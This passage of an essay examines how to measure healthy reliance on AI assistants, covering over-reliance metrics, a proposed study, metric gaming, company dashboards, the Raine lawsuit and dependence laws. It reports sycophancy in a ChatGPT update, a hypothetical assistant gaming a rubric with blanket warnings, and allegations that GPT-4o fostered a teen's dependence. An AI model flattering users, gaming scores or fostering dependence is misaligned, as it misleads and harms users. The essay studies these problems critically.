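A better assistant can change people's scores even if their behavior stays the same. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as a final decision that matches the experts' answer. This measure works within an experiment where everyone gets the same advice, but not for comparing experiments. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), one assistant was right 71% of the time and another 64%. Someone who copied every answer would score seven points higher with the first. The studies described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, which compare people's accuracy with and without an AI, have the same problem.

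*Adjust for Trust* counts how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong. This rate can rise when the assistant improves, because a better assistant also makes different mistakes. Suppose Ruth's old assistant made 20 mistakes in 100 answers, 12 obvious and 8 subtle. She caught 10 of the obvious ones and 2 of the subtle ones, so she accepted 8 of the 20, or 40%. Its replacement makes only 4 mistakes in 100 answers, all subtle. She catches 1 and accepts 3, or 75%. Her over-reliance rate has almost doubled, although she still catches a quarter of the subtle mistakes and now accepts 3 wrong answers instead of 8.

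Checking rates have a similar problem. A rate that was prudent with a weaker model may be wasteful with a better one, because a check is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the effort. Suppose 60 of the old assistant's 100 answers were worth checking, and Ruth checked 45 of those and 5 of the others. With the new assistant, only 20 of 100 answers are worth checking, and she checks 18 of those and 7 of the others. Her checking rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, which could be misread as a decline in critical thinking, but she now makes 90% of the worthwhile checks instead of 75%, and a smaller share of the needless ones.

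Researchers should correct scores from different years before comparing them. At a minimum, they should report how often the assistant was wrong, what kinds of mistakes it made, and how many of each kind people caught. They could also save a set of the assistant's replies and reuse it in later years, as exam boards reuse some questions to compare candidates from different years.

Suppose researchers test one group on a set of saved assistant replies in 2027. In 2029, they give half of a similar group the same replies and the other half new ones. If the results on the saved replies differ between 2027 and 2029, that would suggest that people had changed. A difference between the two halves in 2029 would come from the replies. This wouldn't work for long conversations, because saved replies can't be adapted to what a new user says. People who are used to better assistants may also catch the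 old mistakes because they look odd.

Questionnaires can also go out of date. Being unable to go a day without AI may indicate dependence while AI is a website that people choose to open, but it will indicate much less if employers build AI into every program their staff use.

### Validation without a true value

Researchers can test a cheap thermometer against a better one, but they have no better instrument for healthy reliance because people disagree about what it is. If the shopkeeper did badly on a test of his French but well on a measure of endorsement, neither result would count against the other measure, since the two apply different standards. Two measures can contradict each other only if researchers meant them to measure the same thing.

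Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity has to include the values behind a score and the social consequences of using it. Sireci and Benítez take a similar view, but acknowledge critics who think a test's use matters less than whether it measures what it is supposed to. That objection is stronger for a reading test, because people largely agree on what reading is. Deciding what a test of healthy reliance should measure already involves choosing between the abilities users retain, their wellbeing and their own wishes.

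Researchers have to validate a score for a stated use, such as comparing two assistants or choosing which trainees need more practice working without an assistant. The California State Personnel Board quotes a rule from the Standards that anyone who uses a test in a way nobody has validated must justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary.

A single overall score would be especially hard to justify. Verí recommends keeping reliance, trust and dependency separate, and suggests rules that prevent a strength in one area from offsetting a failure in another. If someone checked every figure an assistant gave them but had stopped speaking to their friends, an average score would hide both facts.

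### A study that could be run

One study of about a thousand people could fill many of the gaps in the table. Researchers might recruit people in their first years of office work, who still have skills to learn, and give them all the same assistant. At the start, everyone would fill in a checking scale and a dependence scale, answer 40 questions with errors planted in half of the assistant's advice, and write a short report alone. They would repeat these tasks two weeks later, with different questions of equal difficulty, to show how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

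For the next eight weeks, half of the participants, chosen at random, would use a version of the assistant that encourages checking. Whenever it gave facts or figures, it would point out the claim that would do the most harm if wrong and suggest a source outside the chat to check it against. The other half would get suggestions of the same length about layout. All participants would share their conversation logs, and 200 would also let the researchers record their screens. Everyone would then go two days without AI and repeat the questionnaires and the planted-error test.

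Three months later, participants would write another report alone, with a bonus for good work so that the result reflects more than effort. After six months, they would answer questions about their social ties. These could follow *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people reported, before and after five days with a chatbot, how comfortable they would be asking a friend, an acquaintance, an expert or a chatbot for advice. The researchers should also ask participants whom they actually turned to the last time they needed help.

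With 500 people finishing in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness in the withdrawal experiment was too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. Researchers would mainly use the social survey to test whether earlier scores predict later social ties, after adjusting for the ties people had at the start. With all 1,000 people, they could detect a correlation of about 0.09.

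If the prompts didn't change how people worked, this would count against the prompts and not the measures. Other results would count against a particular measure, and the researchers should write them down before collecting any data:

- The checking scale would look bad if people with the prompts reported more checking but their screen recordings showed no increase. They would probably have learned only what the researchers wanted to hear.
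- Counts of checks from the recordings would be of little use if people who opened more outside sources left just as many errors in their work.
- The decision scores would be unreliable if the odd and even questions ranked people differently. They would lack validity if people who caught the planted errors missed similar ones in their own documents.
- The dependence scale would be in trouble if high scorers coped with the two days without AI as easily as low scorers did, and worked as well.
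- The unaided report would be a poor measure of kept abilities if it didn't predict the quality of people's ordinary work during those two days.
- A log classifier would fail as a measure of checking if it couldn't tell the people who checked, according to the recordings, from those who didn't. This seems quite likely, since people do much of their checking outside the chat.
- The social survey would be doubtful if participants' answers disagreed with those of a friend they had named at the start.
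- A benchmark would have failed if it rated the version with prompts much higher, but the people who used that version neither checked more nor caught more errors.

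## How the measures are misused

A benchmark that measures healthy reliance well one year could measure it poorly the next, if developers spent the year training their assistants to score well on it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy.

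### Scores as targets

Suppose Ruth's assistant gives her 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. It suggests checking 20 of the 100, including 8 of the wrong ones. She follows half of these suggestions, so she makes 10 checks, and on average 4 of them are of wrong answers. The developer starts rewarding the assistant for suggesting checks, and it learns to add "please verify this" to every answer. Its score on a rubric that looks for such advice rises from 20% to 100%. Ruth still has time for only 10 checks, and the suggestions no longer help her choose which answers to check. If she picks at random, she will check only 1 wrong answer on average.

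Each warning is reasonable by itself, but a warning on every answer carries no information. The advice to talk to a friend can lose its effect in the same way. If the assistant ends every conversation about a quarrel with that advice, Ruth will soon stop reading it.

Users can also appear to check an AI's work without doing so. If Ruth's firm counted how often trainees opened the client's accounts before handing in a summary, she could open them in another tab and close them without reading them. If a manager praised the trainees with the most checks, the count would soon rise, even if the trainees read the accounts no more than before.

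With reliance scores, this is still only a fear, but something similar has happened with user ratings. OpenAI admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. OpenAI withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. Ratings were always a risky target, given that users of Claude rated potentially disempowering conversations above average.

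Penalising needless advice is a partial remedy. Before the change, Ruth's assistant suggested checking 80% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones, a difference of 67 percentage points. Afterwards, it suggested checking every answer, so the difference fell to zero. A rubric that scored this difference would give the developer no reason to add blanket warnings. However, someone would have to establish which answers were wrong, which is impossible for a message about a quarrel.

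Developers could instead measure what users do, such as how many planted errors they catch. These results are harder to fake, but developers would have to recruit people again for every new model. Keeping the test conversations secret costs less, but then outsiders can't judge whether the test is any good.

### Companies that grade themselves

A company that measures its own users' reliance decides what counts as healthy, holds the data and earns more if people keep coming back. This can bias the measure even if everyone involved is honest, because when several definitions are defensible, people easily prefer the one that favors their product.

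Anthropic's Reflect dashboard, launched in July 2026, summarises what people have used Claude for and when, over periods of one month to a year (Anthropic, *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). People can set quiet hours or schedule a reminder to take a break, and can dismiss either. The dashboard also occasionally shows a question, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. This question concerns both whether people keep their abilities and whether they endorse how they rely on AI, and few measures cover both.

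Some commentators saw Reflect as a sincere attempt to help people use Claude less. *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* (Bonifacic, 2026) compared it to a phone's screen-time tool. Anthropic also took advice from outside groups, including the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital.

Others saw Claude's Reflect feature as a way to keep customers. AInauten's *Anthropic’s new Claude feature is quietly selling you on AI* summarises an argument from the news site TechCrunch that Reflect presents Claude as an everyday part of work and quietly reinforces dependence on it. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026) notes that the dashboard can suggest uses people haven't tried yet.

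The design supports both readings. According to Anthropic's help page *See your monthly recap*, each observation about a person's skills comes with a next step, such as creating a project, which stores the background to a piece of work so the person needn't explain it again. This might save Ruth ten minutes a day. It would also give her another reason to do the work in Claude, and none of Anthropic's examples of next steps is to do a task without Claude.

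The recap also leaves out Claude Code and another Anthropic tool, Cowork. A programmer who spends twenty hours a week in Claude Code and two in the chat window would get a recap of only the chat. At launch the dashboard didn't show time spent, although Anthropic said it would add this soon.

Anthropic could test which reading is closer to the truth by giving the Reflect dashboard to a random half of its users. It could then publish how much each half went on to use Claude, what they could do alone and whether they endorsed their use. If people with the dashboard simply used Claude more, that would support the critics, but not conclusively, since some of those people may have found uses they were glad of.

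OpenAI's statement on ChatGPT has a similar tension. OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it sees as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes that people ChatGPT helps will subscribe.

The aims of preserving users' abilities and bringing users back agree as long as people return because the help was good. But suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT every week how to lay out a client summary, and after two months she has learned to do it and stops asking. Her abilities have improved, which is a success by the first aim, but she appears in the return figures as a lost user. A colleague who never learns and asks every week for years appears in the same figures as a satisfied customer.

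Even responses to a break reminder are hard to interpret. In the example pictured in its statement, OpenAI asks whether it's a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A click on the second might mean that the person is stopping, is grateful or just wants to close the box. OpenAI could truthfully report how many reminders it had shown without knowing how many breaks people took.

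The conflict of interest is therefore well documented, but there is only a suspicion that it led either company to choose a misleading measure. The obvious remedy is for outsiders to choose the definitions and check the labels. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers chose the definitions but did not check the labels. Checking them would take away some of users' privacy unless enough users volunteered their conversations, and volunteers may not be typical.

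### Blaming the user

Most measures of reliance describe what a person did, so they make it easy to blame that person when something goes wrong. If an employee doesn't check a wrong figure from the assistant, the mistake looks like theirs, even if the assistant presented a guess as fact and their manager left them no time to check it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say the complaint alleges that GPT-4o cultivated a psychological dependence in Adam and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), it also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were, but that the company put engagement and session length before his safety.

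OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

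In a passage of the filing that Futurism quotes, OpenAI also argued that Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to his death, to the extent that anything caused it. The company said he had bypassed its safety measures, which its terms of use forbid. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* adds that the company pointed to a help page warning users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without independently verifying it.

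Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He said the company was accusing Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Two of OpenAI's arguments resemble measures that researchers use. One is that users should verify output, which is good practice for an accountant checking a column of figures. OpenAI's legal defence made this an obligation and applied it to a teenager in distress. It is also unclear how someone confiding in a chatbot would verify its replies, since most of what it says is not a claim that anyone could look up.

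The other is the count of referrals, which covers what ChatGPT wrote but not what happened as a result. According to the same filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored. If so, when ChatGPT suggested that he reach out to someone he trusted, it was repeating advice that he thought had already failed. A hundred referrals also mean little unless we know how many messages there were and what the others said. An assistant could refer someone to a helpline in one message and undermine the referral in the next.

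OpenAI is right that the whole record matters. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats and OpenAI's answer supplied the missing context. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and in December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The dispute is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) said the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

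In the Raine case, OpenAI answered a claim about its product partly by pointing to the user's conduct. It relied on its terms and the chat history, so the case is not an example of a misused reliance score. But companies now have records they could use in the same way. If a user dismissed forty break reminders, for example, the company could cite each one as evidence that it warned them.

One safeguard would be to require a measure of the assistant's behaviour alongside any measure of the user's. Anyone who reports that a person didn't check would also have to report whether the assistant had made checking easy or discouraged it. In court, both sides would need the full conversation, including its most private parts. Ignoring the user's conduct would be simpler, but it would treat an adult who works hard to defeat the assistant's safeguards like someone who followed the assistant's lead.

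### Scoring employees and students

Employers have begun to judge individual staff on their use of AI, mostly on whether they use it enough. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. Such a policy gives workers a reason to use an assistant even where it doesn't help.

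Schools have more often tried to detect AI use than to judge its quality. Many have run students' essays through programs that estimate whether AI wrote them. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of these programs on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the programs labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The programs have changed since then, but students whose schools wrongly accused them because of the results could have done little to prove that they wrote their own essays.

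Scoring people on whether they rely on AI *well* seems to be a fear so far rather than an established practice. A firm that already counts how much its employees use AI could plausibly start doing it, and the scores would look scientific because researchers had validated the measures, though only for comparing groups.

Suppose a firm gives 200 trainees a test of how well they check AI output, with a reliability of 0.7, and sends the lowest 20 for retraining. The typical error in one trainee's score (the standard error of measurement) is 0.55 standard deviations. If scores and true ability both follow bell curves, about 8 of the 20 weakest trainees will not be sent for retraining, and the same number of stronger trainees will be sent instead.

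The same test would be good enough to compare two offices of 100 trainees each. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, so the typical error in an office's average is a tenth of the typical error in one trainee's score, or 0.055 standard deviations. The firm could use the results to decide which office needs better training, but they still wouldn't be good grounds for telling Ruth that she is a poor checker.

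Some errors are systematic, however. Suppose Ruth prints her client's accounts and checks the figures with a pencil. A program that records her screen will miss this every time, so averaging fifty recordings won't correct the error. If people who check on paper are equally common in both offices, the comparison between the offices is still fair. But individual scores will be unfair to those people every year.

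A longer test reduces the random error in the scores. To raise the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9, the firm would need a test nearly four times as long, or about 154 questions instead of 40. That would take each trainee most of a working day, and it would still miss the checking Ruth does with a pencil. A conversation would help her more. Before acting on the score, her manager can ask how she checked the summary and find out in a minute, provided that she isn't afraid to answer.

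How accurate the score needs to be depends on what the firm does with it. If the firm gives the 20 trainees an extra afternoon of practice, the 8 flagged by mistake lose an afternoon. If it fires them, no test now available is accurate enough to justify the decision. One way to protect staff is to keep the data from employers. For example, Reflect isn't available on Claude's Team or Enterprise plans, so a firm can't ask staff on those plans for their recaps, but those staff can't see their own patterns either.

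### Norms that fit some people badly

A score is high or low only in comparison with other people's scores, and researchers have mostly studied students. Those students usually have classmates, reasonable health and a good command of the language they answer in. People who lack these may look dependent on AI when they are coping sensibly.

Reliance that raises a person's score on a dependence scale can arguably make them more independent. A woman who has moved to a country whose language she reads poorly might use an assistant for letters from her daughter's school, her landlord and the tax office. If she opens it every day, uses it in many parts of her life and panics when it's down, most of the scales would count this towards dependence. But the assistant lets her deal with her landlord herself, when she would otherwise have to ask her eleven-year-old daughter to read the landlord's letters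 aloud.

She may learn the language more slowly, as the Turkish pupils with an ordinary chatbot learned less mathematics, and in five years she may regret it. But whether her reliance is healthy depends on what she would otherwise do, and a scale with questions only about the assistant doesn't measure that.

The classifier in *Who's in Charge?* makes an exception for people with other support. Someone with close friends could therefore talk through a quarrel with an assistant all evening without being flagged, while a widower with nobody to call might be flagged for the same conversation. This distinction is reasonable, because the widower has more to lose if the assistant treats him badly. But the label describes his circumstances as much as anything he did, and telling him to call a friend may only remind him that he has none.

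It is documented that these norms have a narrow base and fit some cases badly, such as that of the Ukrainian who talks to friends through a bot. The fear is that companies will act on such scores by restricting or lecturing the people with the fewest alternatives.

Researchers could improve these measures simply by asking people what they would do without the assistant, and by having disabled people, migrants and people who live alone help write the questions. However, no single cut-off would then apply to everyone. Companies could also excuse users' dependence on their assistants, since almost any dependence can sound reasonable if the user is lonely enough. The assistant may even contribute to a user's loneliness, so exempting isolated people would hide the users whom researchers most need to find.

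### Laws about dependence

Governments have started to put such concerns into law. China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, dated 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

The Cyberspace Administration of China's earlier draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, observed that much would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots.

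The draft applied to services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final version applies only to those that offer *continuing* emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the final rules include duties to guard against addiction and don't cover services without ongoing emotional interaction. The rules would presumably cover a companion app but not an assistant that only drafts Ruth's summaries.

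The regulators revised the draft, so its wording may not match what providers must assess today. But a provider with a duty to prevent addiction will probably want a way to find users who are becoming addicted, whether or not the law prescribes one.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026, doesn't require anyone to assess dependence. As passed, it requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without any personal information.

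That last number can be misread in the way the Raine case shows. Suppose a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next. Perhaps twice as many users were in danger, or the company got better at noticing them, or it set its classifier to flag any mention of sadness. Only the last would be a case of Goodhart's law, and readers couldn't tell from the report which it was. It would help if the company also reported the number of users and the classifier's false alarm rate, but measuring that rate would require people to read a sample of very private conversations.

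辛 (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in California and New York in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and sees a difference of principle. The American laws let people decide how close to get to an AI and bear the consequences, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. The American approach risks blaming users for the effects of products designed to keep them engaged, while the Chinese approach risks letting officials or companies decide which relationships are good for people.

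The two approaches also require different data. A break reminder needs only a clock and, in California, some idea of the user's age. To assess dependence, a provider has to analyse what people say, including the great majority who are not dependent, and keep the results for weeks or months, because a single conversation rarely reveals a habit. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* and a companion entry list both a design requirement and a user identification requirement among the Chinese rules. A provider that combined the two could end up with a list of lonely users by name. Most of the entries might be wrong, as with the illustrative classifier whose flags were correct only 12% of the time.

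Collecting less data about users would mean protecting fewer people. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final Chinese rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and want mental state to count as well. That could bring in a fifty-year-old widower, whom a rule based on age alone would miss. But it would also require a company to infer the mental health of everyone who uses its app.

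Providers could reduce the danger by running the assessment on the user's own phone, showing the result only to the user and sending the regulator only totals. Outsiders could then not easily check whether the classifier worked, and nobody would step in if a user ignored the result. These drawbacks seem acceptable for adults who aren't in immediate danger, but they are much harder to accept for a 15-year-old.
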